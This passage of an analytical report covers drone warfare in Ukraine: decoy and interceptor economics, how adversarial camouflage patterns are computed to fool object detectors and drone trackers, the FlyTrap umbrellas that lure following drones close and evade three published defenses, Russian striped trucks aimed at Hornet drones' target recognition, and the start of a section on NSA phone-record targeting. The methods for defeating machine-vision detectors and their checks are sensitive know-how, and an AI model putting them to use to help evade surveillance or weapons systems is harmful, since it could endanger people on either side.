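Prices are less certain than shares, because Ukraine has published no official price for the decoys. Kyiv Post puts a Gerbera at about $10,000 and a Shahed at $50,000 to $75,000, but Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* (2026) puts a Gerbera at $2,000 to $3,000. Interceptor drones usually sold for $1,140 to $2,275 on Ukraine's Brave1 defense marketplace in March 2026. An advanced interceptor missile for the American Patriot system costs around $4 million.

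### When a wrong shot costs little

These prices determine how much a defender needs to know before firing. Suppose an approaching drone is armed with probability p, an armed drone does damage D if it gets through, and a shot costs C and always hits. Firing is worthwhile when

p · D > C

If D is $200,000 (an invented figure), a $2,000 interceptor is worth launching whenever p exceeds 1%. A $4 million missile is worth launching only if the drone is heading for something far more valuable. Since around 60% of the drones are armed, a crew with enough cheap interceptors can fire at everything that resembles a Geran on radar, including decoys.

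Holding fire on suspected decoys could even do harm. In an attack by 60 armed drones and 40 decoys, firing one $2,000 interceptor at each decoy wastes $80,000. A recognizer that identified every decoy would save that money, but if it also mistook 5% of the armed drones for decoys, three would get through and do $600,000 of damage. The tradeoff is different with Patriot missiles, because firing one at each decoy would cost $160 million and use up most of a month's production, which Frontliner puts at no more than 52 of the current type.

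Cheap interceptors also cost Ukraine less than the decoys they destroy cost Russia, though the size of the gap depends on the disputed price of a Gerbera. If a Gerbera costs $10,000, Russia loses five times what Ukraine spends when a $2,000 interceptor destroys it. If it costs $2,500, the two amounts are nearly equal, and one missed shot means Ukraine spends more than Russia loses.

Decoy makers have an interest in a different argument, that decoys will confuse the software that sorts targets. The head of Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, discusses this effect in a War on the Rocks article on battlefield deception, but he calls it his own proposal and says he has not observed it. He also expects any advantage to be short-lived, because a system trained on confirmed decoys will learn to label them. The experience of Ukrainian crews is some evidence for that, since Ihnat's statements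 suggest that they needed about half a year to learn the differences between decoys and attack drones.

### What the price leaves out

An interceptor's price matters less when too few are within reach of an attack. RUSI points out that cheap interceptors have a very short range, so an attacker can fly around areas where many are concentrated, and covering a whole border takes thousands. Ukraine can thin out an attack over hundreds of kilometers, but a small country may not have that distance. Each crew needs three or four people, and a fast interceptor that misses rarely has enough battery for a second attempt. A crew that chases a decoy may be unavailable when a Geran arrives. According to RUSI, the first Patriot system that Ukraine lost shot down 73 of the 75 Gerans that came at it in succession before the attack overwhelmed it.

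Cheap interceptors also can't stop every drone. In the November week, Ukraine stopped 77% of the jets and 91% of the slower drones, a group that includes the decoys. CSIS estimates that Russia changes its drones every few weeks. Ukraine can also learn quickly, but it takes longer to field what it has learned. The British-Ukrainian Octopus interceptor, which uses image recognition to guide itself in the last part of its flight, was ready for mass production at the start of 2025, but a dispute over intellectual property delayed it until the autumn.

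A drone can still do damage after it is shot down. On the night of November 25, 2026, drones or other weapons hit 18 places in Ukraine and debris fell on 13, according to UNN's *Russia attacked Ukraine with 112 drones, half of them jet-powered* (2026). A damaged drone can fall anywhere and explode on the ground, so interceptor pilots aim for the warhead at the front of a Geran drone to make it explode in the air. Firing at a decoy over a town may endanger people it would have flown past.

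A wrong shot is also a minor loss only when it hits a decoy. Ukraine flies helicopters and its own drones in the same airspace, and shooting one down is a serious loss. After an attack on May 2, 2026, some suspected that Russia had used a copy of a Ukrainian-made drone. This is unconfirmed, but defenders would be reluctant to fire on such a copy for fear of hitting their own side.

Letting a recognized decoy pass can save interceptors, but the decoy may still be dangerous. In March 2025 Ihnat said that crews would not spend expensive weapons on a drone they knew to be a decoy, and that it would just fall somewhere. By May, in Ukrinform's *Ukrainian Air Force warns of threat from decoy drones*, he was warning that some decoys carried explosives. In July the Defence Intelligence of Ukraine (2025) described a new decoy that looks like a small Geran, can carry a warhead of up to 15 kilograms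 and sends back video. Even without explosives, a decoy with a camera can reveal air defense positions for a later attack.

A crew that correctly identifies a small foam drone therefore knows the most that the drone can carry, but even a 15-kilogram warhead can kill people. A drone needs larger wings and a stronger engine to carry 50 or 90 kilograms, so size and engine noise are better evidence of a large warhead than the radar echo is. They are not evidence that a small drone is unarmed. Russia can put explosives in some decoys without changing their appearance, and defenders then have to treat all of them as armed.

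## Experiments with printed patterns against cameras

Interceptors such as the Octopus rely on cameras, which mainly record an object's surface. An opponent can change that surface with paint, film or cloth. Ordinary camouflage hides a target from people by blending it into the background. An adversarial pattern exploits the calculations inside an image recognizer, so the software may fail to detect a car that a person sees at once.

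### How software computes a pattern

An attacker first chooses a detector, software that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. The attacker usually picks an open-source detector, such as a YOLO model, because calculating the pattern requires the detector's internal weights.

The next step is to wrap a trial pattern around a 3D model of the target and render it in many scenes, because a pattern that worked in only one view would fail as soon as the camera moved. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to show a car at 80 locations, in four kinds of light, from 36 directions and at distances of 5 to 40 meters.

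The attacker's software then runs the detector on the rendered images and records its confidence that they contain a car. Because the rendering and the detector both consist of smooth mathematical operations, calculus can show how each spot of color affects that confidence. The software shifts every color slightly in the direction that lowers the confidence, renders new views, and repeats this thousands of times. In symbols, it looks for the pattern T that minimizes

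average over c of s(R(T, c))

where c is a combination of angle, distance and light, R(T, c) is the rendered image, and s is the detector's confidence.

Researchers usually add a penalty for abrupt color changes, because a real camera blurs fine detail. When Liu and colleagues removed this penalty, the attack succeeded in 64% of simulated views, down from 77%, against the detectors they had used to compute the pattern.

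A pattern that works well on average can still fail at particular angles or in particular kinds of light. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives extra weight to the conditions in which its pattern works worst.

### Why surface texture is a weak signal

The first layers of an image detector typically measure edges and color changes a few pixels wide. Later layers combine these into larger parts, such as wheels or sleeves. A detector may rely on surface texture if texture was enough to separate the classes in training, just as the launcher recognizer relied on green paint. Texture is not a conserved feature, because a car's owner can repaint the car without losing anything.

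An invented example shows why a computed pattern can change a recognizer's score far more than a random one. Suppose a simple recognizer adds up 10,000 measurements, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and paint can raise or lower each measurement by 0.02. A random pattern raises the score in about half the places and lowers it in the rest, so the total typically changes by only about 0.02. A computed pattern lowers the score in every place, for a total of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, which is a hundred times as much.

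*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a study from Germany's Fraunhofer research organization, tested patterns that resemble ordinary military camouflage and found that a detector performed much worse on computed patterns than on random ones. The method divides the cloth into 256 irregular cells in a fixed set of printable colors and moves only the points that set the cells' positions. Performance was measured as average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real objects detected with the share of detections that are correct. On computer-generated people dressed in random arrangements of cells, a YOLOv10 detector scored between 0.59 and 0.70, depending on the colors. With computed arrangements, it scored between 0.26 and 0.29.

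Repainting a computed pattern in different colors removed almost all of its effect. Covering a smaller area also weakened the effect. A patch on part of a person, rather than a pattern covering all the clothes, lowered the score only from 0.45 to about 0.4.

### Patterns that work on other detectors

An opponent rarely knows which detector an army uses. A pattern transfers if it also works on a detector the opponent did not use to compute it. In the invented example, suppose a second recognizer has weights of the same size as the first, but only 60% have the same sign. The pattern then lowers the second recognizer's score at 60% of the places and raises it at 40%, which leaves a fifth of the original effect. If only half the signs agree, the effect disappears.

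How well a pattern transfers to other detectors varies widely. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed clothing to hide people from drones. They computed one pattern against a detector called Faster R-CNN, which then missed 93% of the simulated people wearing it. Mask R-CNN, a close relative, missed 96%, but YOLOv3 missed only 40%. A second pattern, computed against YOLOv8, made that detector miss 67% of the people, but YOLOv9, from the same family, missed only 14%.

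The Fraunhofer patterns, computed against one version of YOLOv10, lowered the AP of various YOLO detectors by 0.37 on average. The reduction was 0.18 for the most resistant detector and 0.51 for the least. The detectors were all trained on the same public photo collection, which probably makes it easier for a pattern computed against one to work against the others.

Attackers can make a pattern work better against unfamiliar detectors by computing it against several others at once. Liu and colleagues chose four detectors that tended to change the pattern's colors in different ways, so that it had to exploit weaknesses they shared. The pattern succeeded in 80% to 82% of simulated views against detectors not used to compute it. Patterns computed against two very similar detectors transferred much worse than those computed against two dissimilar ones, and adding a fifth detector to the four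 made little difference. Keeping a detector secret therefore offers limited protection if it resembles publicly available ones.

### From simulated targets to real ones

Patterns usually lose some of their effect on real objects, and the loss can be large. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) report the largest loss in this section in *Adversarial Camouflage*. With funding from the Luxembourg Army, they designed face paint to counter facial recognition. They restricted the patterns to stripes and chevrons so that people could copy them by hand, and used software to choose the widths, angles and colors. After selecting promising patterns on digitally overlaid photos, they used an image generator to add them to faces more realistically. Finally, they painted three patterns on 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photos, including some of unpainted faces for comparison.

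| Study | Target and measure | Digital result | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Car; views in which the detector's confidence falls below 50% | 77% to 82% | 66% to 73% (1:18 model) |
| Lou and colleagues | Car; AP of YOLOv3 without and with the pattern | 0.53 and 0.02 | 0.91 and 0.28 (1:24 model) |
| Borsukiewicz and colleagues | Faces; average recognition accuracy without and with the best pattern | 99% and 26% | 99.5% and 80% (20 people) |
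| Yan and colleagues | People seen from a drone; share missed by Faster R-CNN | 93% | Published only as a chart |
| *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* | Clothed people; AP of YOLOv10 with random and computed patterns | 0.59–0.70 and 0.26–0.29 | No physical test |

Liu and colleagues printed their pattern on film, wrapped it around a model car and photographed it at various angles and distances. The attack's success rate was about 10 percentage points lower than in simulation. They attribute the drop mainly to differences between the simulated scenes and the places where they took the photos.

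Lighting can also weaken a printed pattern, because it changes the colors that reach the camera. Lou and colleagues modeled the car's material separately from the light falling on it, so they could compute the pattern for many kinds of light. With their pattern on a toy car, the YOLOv3 detector scored 0.18 in normal light and 0.36 in low light. An older pattern held the score to 0.23 in normal light but only to 0.82 in low light, not far below the 0.92 for a car with no pattern.

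Simulated and physical tests can also differ in difficulty. In Lou and colleagues' simulation, which included fog, darkness and views from directly overhead, the detector scored only 0.53 on the plain car, compared with 0.91 in their photos. It is therefore fairer to compare percentage reductions. The pattern cut the detector's score by about 96% in simulation and 69% in the photos.

The same problem affects the face-paint results. Each volunteer's photos were all taken on a single day in good, even lighting, so the unpainted faces were very easy to match. Paint reduced the similarity that the software measured between two photos of the same person, but often not by enough to prevent a match. Recognition might fail more often with poor photos or in a search of a huge database. Several volunteers said that their phones would not unlock while they wore the paint, which the researchers think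 may reflect a stricter threshold for a match. This evidence is anecdotal, as they give no count.

The three patterns ranked in the same order on the generated images as on real faces, although the generated images exaggerated their effects. On real faces, accuracy was 95% with a random pattern, 83% with a computed pattern limited to certain colors, and 80% with the best computed pattern without that limit. Simulation therefore seems more useful for choosing between patterns than for predicting how well the chosen one will work.

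Yan and colleagues printed their pattern on a long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers and filmed a person wearing them from a drone. They counted every frame without a detection as a success. This can overstate the pattern's effect, because a detector may also miss a distant person in ordinary clothes. They call the results strong across five detectors, but their chart alone does not separate the pattern's effect from that of distance.

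### An umbrella that misleads drones about distance

Some camera drones can follow a person automatically, and US police departments use them to track people. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a study accepted for the 2026 NDSS security conference, used patterned umbrellas to make such drones fly too close to the person they were following. The software still detects the person, but the pattern changes the size of the box it draws around them.

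The drone stores a picture of its target when tracking begins. In each later frame, a program called a tracker looks for the best match and draws a box around it. The drone turns to keep the box in the center of the image and flies forward or backward to keep its size constant. It doesn't measure distance directly. An object of height s at distance d appears in the image with a height in pixels of

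p = f · s / d

where f depends on the camera. As long as s stays the same, a smaller box means that the target is farther away. The umbrella breaks this assumption by making the tracker draw its box around a small part of the pattern instead of the whole person.

Suppose a drone follows someone at 12 meters, and the open umbrella looks about as tall as the person did. If the tracker draws a box half as tall as before, the drone flies forward until the box regains its original size, at 6 meters. In general, the drone stops at

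d = λ · r · d₀

where d₀ is the starting distance, λ is the height of the umbrella divided by that of the person, and r is the fraction of the umbrella's height that the box covers. To bring the drone closer still, Xie and colleagues computed patterns that work at several distances. As the drone approaches, its camera picks out finer details, and the tracker settles on an even smaller part of the umbrella.

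The researchers first tested this on four open-source trackers whose weights they knew. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone toward the umbrella until the tracker's box was the right size again. Patterns designed for several distances, made for two of the trackers, brought the drone within half a meter of the umbrella in every run, while the other patterns never did. All the patterns brought the drone within 9 meters every time, but that is weaker evidence because some runs started only 6 meters away.

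The team then flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without knowing how their trackers worked.

| Drone | Starting distance | Result in ten flights |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Came within 9 m in six flights and within 6 m in three, with no crashes |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Crashed in six |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Crashed in eight |

Nine meters is close enough for a net gun, and the team used one to catch the Mini 4 Pro. They suspect that this drone, unlike the two lighter models, checks whether its tracking is plausible.

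Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. Its pattern, computed against a tracker called MixFormer, resembles a standing person, so it may work partly by giving the tracker a small human figure to follow. Patterns designed for several distances worked less well on trackers they were not computed for, averaging 4% on the study's digital success measure, compared with 13% for patterns without that feature. An attacker who doesn't know the tracker may therefore have to use a pattern that pulls the drone in less strongly.

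Xie and colleagues also tested three published defenses that look for inconsistencies, the first two on recorded video and the third in a flight simulator. PercepGuard checks whether the box changes shape and moves as a pedestrian's would. It raised an alarm in 61% of cases with the original patterns, but in only 3% after the team redesigned the patterns to produce boxes with human proportions.

VOGUES uses a second detector and a program that estimates body posture to check the tracker's result. Redesigning the patterns lowered its alarm rate from 89% to 52%. An ordinary umbrella set off the alarm in 66% of cases, so an operator could not have relied on the alarm to distinguish the attack from ordinary umbrella use.

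VisionGuard looks for unusual drone movements. It missed the attack at every threshold the team tried, even those that caused false alarms during normal tracking. The attack makes the drone fly forward smoothly, as it would when following a person who is walking away, so its movement is weak evidence of an attack. This test used only one attack sequence of about 130 frames.

All three defenses depend on the camera, either directly or through the movements it causes, so the attacker could get past each one by redesigning the umbrella. A laser rangefinder or radar measures distance by timing a pulse's return, which a printed pattern does not change. The sensor would still need to measure the distance to the right object.

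### Retraining, newer software and more sensors

A detector's owner can add pictures of patterned targets to its training data. As with malicious PDFs, this may not protect against a different attack, and an opponent who obtains the retrained detector can compute a new pattern against it. The Fraunhofer study suggests training on such pictures or on suitably varied images, but tests neither. Xie and colleagues know of no such training for programs that track a single object. One existing defense cleans each image before tracking, but they consider it too slow for a drone.

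Retraining can still help the owner, because it changes the weights that the opponent's pattern exploits. The opponent may then have hundreds of vehicles covered in printed film and no way to find out whether it still works. Missile decoy builders face the same uncertainty when the defense secretly updates its software.

Some evidence suggests that newer detectors are more resistant. Lou and colleagues computed their pattern against YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, and also tested it on two newer ones, DINO and GLIP. In simulation, the pattern lowered DINO's AP only from 0.90 to 0.74 and GLIP's from 0.94 to 0.67. But the test does not show how well either would resist a pattern computed specifically against it.

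Many newer recognizers are transformers, which compare distant parts of an image with one another, while older convolutional networks start from small neighborhoods of pixels. Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that transformers are more robust. The three in their trial recognized 91% to 94% of the faces painted with the best pattern, but a small convolutional network did best, recognizing 97%. Liu and colleagues computed their pattern against detectors that included transformers, and it succeeded against transformers in 71% of the physical views. In digital tests, the umbrella patterns misled MixFormer, also a transformer, more easily than the other trackers. Transformers may therefore appear more robust partly because attackers computed their patterns against older software.

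A pattern printed in ordinary ink doesn't hide a vehicle's heat, but a pattern of insulation can mislead thermal detectors. The Fraunhofer study cites a 2022 experiment in which clothing made with aerogel, a very good insulator, did this even while the wearer moved. The aerogel formed blocks like those of a QR code, which created a false pattern of warm and cool areas. A designer might be able to combine the two methods by printing a color pattern on the outside of such clothing.

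Changing an object's shape can sometimes defeat two sensors at once. Xie and colleagues cite a 2021 study of objects designed to be invisible to both a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Shape affects both sensors, whereas surface color mainly affects the camera.

Two programs that use the same camera are even less independent. Liu and colleagues computed one pattern against both a car detector and a program that estimates distance from a single image. The pattern lowered the detector's AP from 0.94 to 0.46. It also caused an error in estimated distance about seven times as large as the error from a pattern computed only against detectors. Using the distance program to check the detector would have added little protection.

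A person watching the video could notice many of these attacks, because the car or the person under the umbrella remains visible. But the pattern may not look suspicious. In a survey of 200 people in the United States, only about 6% found the FlyTrap umbrella suspicious. The Fraunhofer patterns look like normal camouflage, so an observer would have to notice that the software had missed a person. That is hard when people see only the images the software selects.

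### What toy cars and public detectors say about fielded systems

Lou and colleagues photographed their 1:24 model from 20 to 50 centimeters away, which corresponds to a real car at about 5 to 12 meters. A reconnaissance drone may be hundreds of meters from its target. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a camera shows a car 4.7 meters long as about 390 pixels at 12 meters but only 9 at 500 meters. At that size the pattern's details blur together, though the detector also has very few pixels from which to recognize the car. A zoom lens restores the detail, but haze and vibration still affect the image in ways a tabletop test does not capture.

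Real vehicles also collect mud, fade and carry equipment that covers part of the paint. The Fraunhofer study hints at how much this could matter. Making a single dark green much lighter in one of its patterns raised the detector's AP by 0.17, about half of what the computed pattern had removed. Small color changes had much less effect, but a layer of dust can change every color at once.

Military recognizers may also have been trained on images that outsiders have never seen. The detectors that the Fraunhofer team and Lou and colleagues attacked were trained mostly on everyday photos, in which people and cars are large and near the center. A recognizer trained on aerial or thermal images could have quite different weights, so patterns probably transfer less well to a military recognizer than they do between public detectors. But an opponent who captures a drone may be able to extract its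 software and compute a pattern specifically for it. Xie and colleagues consider this feasible, and their flights show that an attack can sometimes work on a closed product even without extracting its software.

Most of these results also measure success on single images, while a drone circling a target photographs it many times. If a pattern hides a car in 70% of views, and success in each view is independent, it hides the car in all of ten views only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). The real chance is higher because neighboring video frames look alike, so a detector that misses the car in one frame tends to miss it in the next. But a moving camera may still find the car by reaching an angle where the pattern works poorly. Liu and colleagues found that most earlier patterns worked much worse when the camera viewed the car from the side at a low angle.

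Accepting a detection from any single view makes hiding harder but adds false alarms, as combining several sensors does. If the recognizer wrongly flags a harmless car in 1% of independent views, the chance of at least one false alarm across ten views is almost 10%.

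## Painted trucks and covered aircraft in the war in Ukraine

Russian forces have used old tires, paint and mannequins to change what Ukrainian cameras record. Photographs and videos show these measures in use, but analysts have mostly inferred their purpose, and their effect is largely unknown.

### What appeared at airfields and on roads

In August 2023, Russian bombers began to appear with tires laid over their wings. A satellite image of the Engels air base from August 28 shows a Tu-95 covered this way. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, says his publication was the first to suggest that the tires were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare a camera image with a stored picture of the target. He considers this confirmed by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, who said in 2024 that many computer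 vision models have difficulty recognizing a plane with tires on its wings. She gave no figures and was speaking about such models in general, not about a Ukrainian missile.

*Rusové malují bombardéry na zem. Má to ošálit ukrajinské drony* (Lidovky.cz) reports that satellite images from September 29, 2023, showed two flat white outlines of a Tu-95 bomber. The outlines are decoys, unlike the tires, which may help hide real bombers. One outline also had tires on it, which would make sense if Ukraine had already trained its recognition software on tire-covered bombers. The newspaper doubts that the outlines work, because even coarse satellite images show that they have no height.

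Striped trucks appeared at the end of May 2026. *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), published on May 31 by the Russian site www1.ru, describes a KAMAZ truck in black and white stripes and says the pattern is a countermeasure to the Hornet, a US-made attack drone. The photographs that Newdick describes show KAMAZ and Ural trucks in two patterns, one of fairly straight stripes and one of leaf-like swirls, with paint even on the tires, but they do not show how many trucks are painted this way.

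Dummy soldiers imitating the mobile teams that shoot down drones followed in November 2026. OBOZ.UA's *Окупанти встановлюють біля доріг макети вогневих груп* reports that Russia is installing them on a mass scale, but the video it describes shows only three vehicles along a short stretch of road. The vehicles no longer run, according to UA.News' *Occupiers are placing dummy machine-gunners on old cars to distract Ukrainian drones* (2026).

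The Ukrainian analysts who published the images think the dummies are probably meant for drones that find targets by themselves, though Focus' *Манекены в боевой экипировке у дорог* (2026) notes that this is a supposition. Mannequins had already appeared at the front in 2024, when observers assumed that Russia wanted to fool human drone pilots, according to UNIAN's *Росіяни розставляють на передовій манекени-приманки для fpv-дронів*. A mannequin beside a road is therefore weak evidence of an attempt to fool software.

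### How a Hornet selects its target

The Hornet is a polystyrene drone with a two-meter wingspan. It costs about $6,000 and carries a 4.5-kilogram payload, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a repost of a France 24 article. In published videos, the drone flies along a road, a red square marks a truck, and the drone dives at the truck.

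In *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026), an officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov describes how units find and attack vehicles. Each unit takes a section of road, learns from intelligence staff which vehicles and cargoes to look for first, and sends drones to search. Both the operator and the software can pick out targets, and software guides the drone in the last part of its flight. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reports that an operator can choose an object, which the software may have flagged, and leave the attack to the drone. One person could then oversee several drones.

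Accounts differ on whether a person has to choose the Hornet's targets. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, says the drone can recognize a Russian truck and select it without a link to its pilot, but that the precise role of AI is unclear. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a Janes reference work that describes the drone's system as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defense technology initiative, told RFE/RL that strikes are "always authorized by a human". The manufacturer declined to comment to France 24.

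These claims are compatible if Barros and Janes are describing what the drone can do and Brave1 is describing what Ukraine allows. The Azov officer describes both, saying that the whole process can run without a person "if necessary" but that his unit's policy is for the operator to decide. He also says that a person "usually" makes the final decision, so there may be exceptions, and outsiders have no way to check how often they occur.

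Rozouvan's unnamed defense source says that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. That is about 110 drones a day, few enough for people to approve every strike, so the number does not show that machines are making the decisions. A lost connection is a stronger reason to let machines decide, because if jamming cuts the link to a drone 150 kilometers behind the front, the drone is wasted unless it can attack on its own.

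### Why unfamiliar paint can hide a truck from software

Like the launcher recognizer that relied on green paint, software trained on Russian military vehicles probably relies on forest green and the letter Z, a symbol of the invasion, according to RFE/RL. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, says stripes would certainly affect a detector whose training images did not include them. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin says the new paint puts trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the training images.

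Suppose a recognizer gives a vehicle 3 points for the shape of a heavy truck and 2 for dark green paint, and reports an army truck when the total reaches 5. It would report a green KAMAZ, which scores 5, but not a striped one, which scores 3, the same as a white delivery truck. It may still detect that the striped KAMAZ is a truck, but it has lost the paint as evidence that the truck belongs to the army. Shape can't replace that evidence, because civilians drive KAMAZ trucks too.

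A neural network produces a confidence score instead of points. If the paint lowers this score below the level set for an attack, a drone will pass the truck by (Fast Company, 2026).

Researchers compute adversarial patterns against the software they want to fool, but Russia probably did not design the stripes this way. Its forces captured a Hornet without the software that makes it work, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. If the stripes were not computed against that software, they work only as long as they are unfamiliar to it.

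A person recognizes a striped truck immediately from its cab, wheels and cargo bed, and the stripes stand out against fields and trees, where dark green would blend in. Newdick therefore thinks the paint is probably meant for the search phase, when software may be scanning the road with no person watching. Stripes would help most against an operator who oversees many drones and sees only what the software flags, but they make the truck easier to find for an operator who watches the live video.

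### Heat under the stripes

Striped paint does not hide a vehicle's heat. Black and white paints give off infrared radiation about equally well, so a hot engine or exhaust looks much the same to a thermal camera under either color. In strong sunlight the black stripes may get warmer than the white ones and show up faintly, but the truck remains visible. Cameras that use shorter infrared wavelengths mostly record reflected light, so they do show the stripes.

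Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, says that Ukrainian drones reportedly carry both ordinary and thermal cameras. She expects the paint to offer very little protection if the thermal camera does most of the detecting, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), also a France 24 repost. Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defense institute, adds that the paint's protection depends a lot on how the drone combines its cameras and whether the truck also has thermal camouflage.

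Heat is better evidence that a vehicle has been running than that it belongs to an army. In the points example, a thermal camera could show that the striped KAMAZ has a warm engine, but it would show the same for the delivery truck. It should do better against the dummy gun crews, because a vehicle that doesn't run has a cold engine, though Russia could imitate a warm one with a small heater.

### No published measurement

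None of the coverage of the tires, stripes and dummies reports a measured effect on a recognition system in use. Newdick writes that it remains to be seen whether the truck paint will succeed. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) says there is no reliable data on the dummies. A Russian blogger quoted by France 24 doubts that the stripes will affect modern software at all.

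Counting strikes would not settle the question. A monitoring group identified 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May, according to Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026), but nobody outside the drone units knows how many trucks the drones flew past. When the software overlooks a truck, there is no strike video to publish. Ukraine could fly drones with the same recognition software over striped and plain trucks and compare the results, but it would have good reason to keep them secret.

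Fast Company reports that software using radar images identified camouflaged Russian warships in port with over 90% accuracy. Such radar doesn't record color, so the result doesn't show how paint affects identification from camera images.

The British navy's "dazzle" paint of the First World War is a poor precedent, though it is often cited as one. The patterns were supposed to make a submarine commander misjudge a ship's course so that his torpedo would miss, whereas a drone corrects its aim until it hits. The navy's figures from 1918 were also ambiguous. According to Fast Company, submarines attacked painted ships on 1.47% of voyages and unpainted ones on 1.12%, but 43% of the painted ships that were hit sank, compared with 54% of the unpainted ones.

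### A model of repainting and relearning

Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. Ukraine would retrain the software on thousands of images of the painted trucks, Russia would change the paint, and the cycle would start again.

The following model of this race is this report's own. Suppose Russia repaints all its trucks on the same day, once every T days. Ukraine's relearning time is R days. After each repainting the recognizer is out of date for R days and current for the other T − R, so it is current for at most this share of the time:

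(T − R) / T = 1 − R/T

If T is no greater than R, the share is zero, because the next pattern appears before Ukraine has learned the last one.

| Days between repaintings (T) | Days to relearn (R) | Recognizer is current for at most |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 89% of the time |
| 30 | 10 | 67% |
| 30 | 20 | 33% |
| 10 | 10 | 0% |

An outdated recognizer may still be useful. If it finds 80% of trucks when current and 30% when out of date (invented figures), it finds about 63% on average with T = 30 and R = 10.

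The assumption that all trucks change on one day favors Russia. Suppose that painting the fleet takes 20 days at a steady pace, and that Ukraine starts relearning when the first truck appears and finishes 10 days later. The new pattern then doesn't protect trucks painted in the last 10 days, and it protects the average truck for only 2.5 days, compared with 10 if Russia repainted the whole fleet at once. But Ukraine may struggle to photograph a new pattern thousands of times while only a few trucks have it. Newdick notes that developers can train such software in a digital environment, which would let them add the stripes to a computer model of a truck instead of waiting for photographs.

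RFE/RL suggests that the swirling pattern may be a second step in this race. But Newdick's article of June 1, published a day after www1.ru reported the first striped truck, already shows both patterns. Two workshops with different ideas would explain this just as well as a reaction to retraining. The Azov officer said in June that Ukraine already had answers to the countermeasures it expected, but he gave no details and had an interest in sounding confident.

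Russia could also paint a different pattern on every truck, so that learning one would help little with the next. Newdick is unsure how hard endlessly varied patterns would be to overcome. Ukraine could respond by training the recognizer to ignore paint, but paint also helps distinguish an army truck from a civilian one.

### Civilian vehicles on the same roads

Ukraine has destroyed trucks on roads that military and civilian vehicles share, according to RFE/RL. De Cubber warns that the range of targets must stay narrow, and that a recognizer trained on military buses must not extend that category to school buses. But a recognizer has to generalize somewhat to find a disguised truck.

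One possible fix in the points example is to lower the threshold from 5 points to 3, so that the shape of a heavy truck is enough. Another is to keep the threshold at 5 but give 2 points for black and white stripes.

| Vehicle (invented example) | Original rule | Lower threshold | Points for stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green army truck | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Striped army truck | Missed | Reported | Reported |
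| Army truck with a new pattern | Missed | Reported | Missed |
| White delivery truck | Not reported | Reported | Not reported |
| Delivery truck with a striped design | Not reported | Reported | Reported |

The second fix, training drones to recognize the new patterns, does much less harm. Newdick points out that drones could learn to hunt for these patterns because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. That argument is more convincing near the front than on a highway with civilian traffic. Marijan cautions that software trained too aggressively on a pattern could flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. This fix also stops working once the trucks are repainted in a different pattern, which pressures Ukraine to use the first fix.

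The harm from a lower threshold depends on the traffic. Suppose 50 army trucks and 950 civilian vehicles use a road in a day. With a strict threshold, the recognizer flags 20 of the army trucks and 2 of the civilian vehicles as army trucks. With a lower one, it flags 45 army trucks and 95 civilian vehicles, so about two thirds of the flagged vehicles are civilian. An operator who caught nine out of ten of these errors would still approve attacks on 9 or 10 civilian vehicles, compared with the 2 that would be attacked under the strict threshold with no operator.

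Human pilots also hit civilian vehicles. People usually steer short-range drones by live video, and UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025) reports that attacks with these drones killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025, before the Hornet campaign. Russian attacks on Ukrainian-held territory caused 89% of these casualties. The rest occurred in Russian-occupied territory, including in strikes on public transport and clearly marked ambulances. The UN count does not separate mistakes from deliberate attacks, so it cannot show how often an operator would catch a recognizer's error.

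## Phone records: recognizing people by behavior

On camera, an unarmed militant looks the same as an unarmed farmer. Intelligence agencies have therefore looked for militants in phone records, which show whom a person called, when, and roughly from where. Analysts search the records for strangers who behave like known militants, whereas face recognition compares someone with a stored picture of the same person. Nearly everyone in a country may own a phone, so even a very low error rate can affect thousands of people.

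### SKYNET: looking for couriers among 55 million phones

In June 2012, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications, presented an experiment in finding couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. The news site The Intercept (2015) published their slides, *SKYNET* (2012), after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked them.

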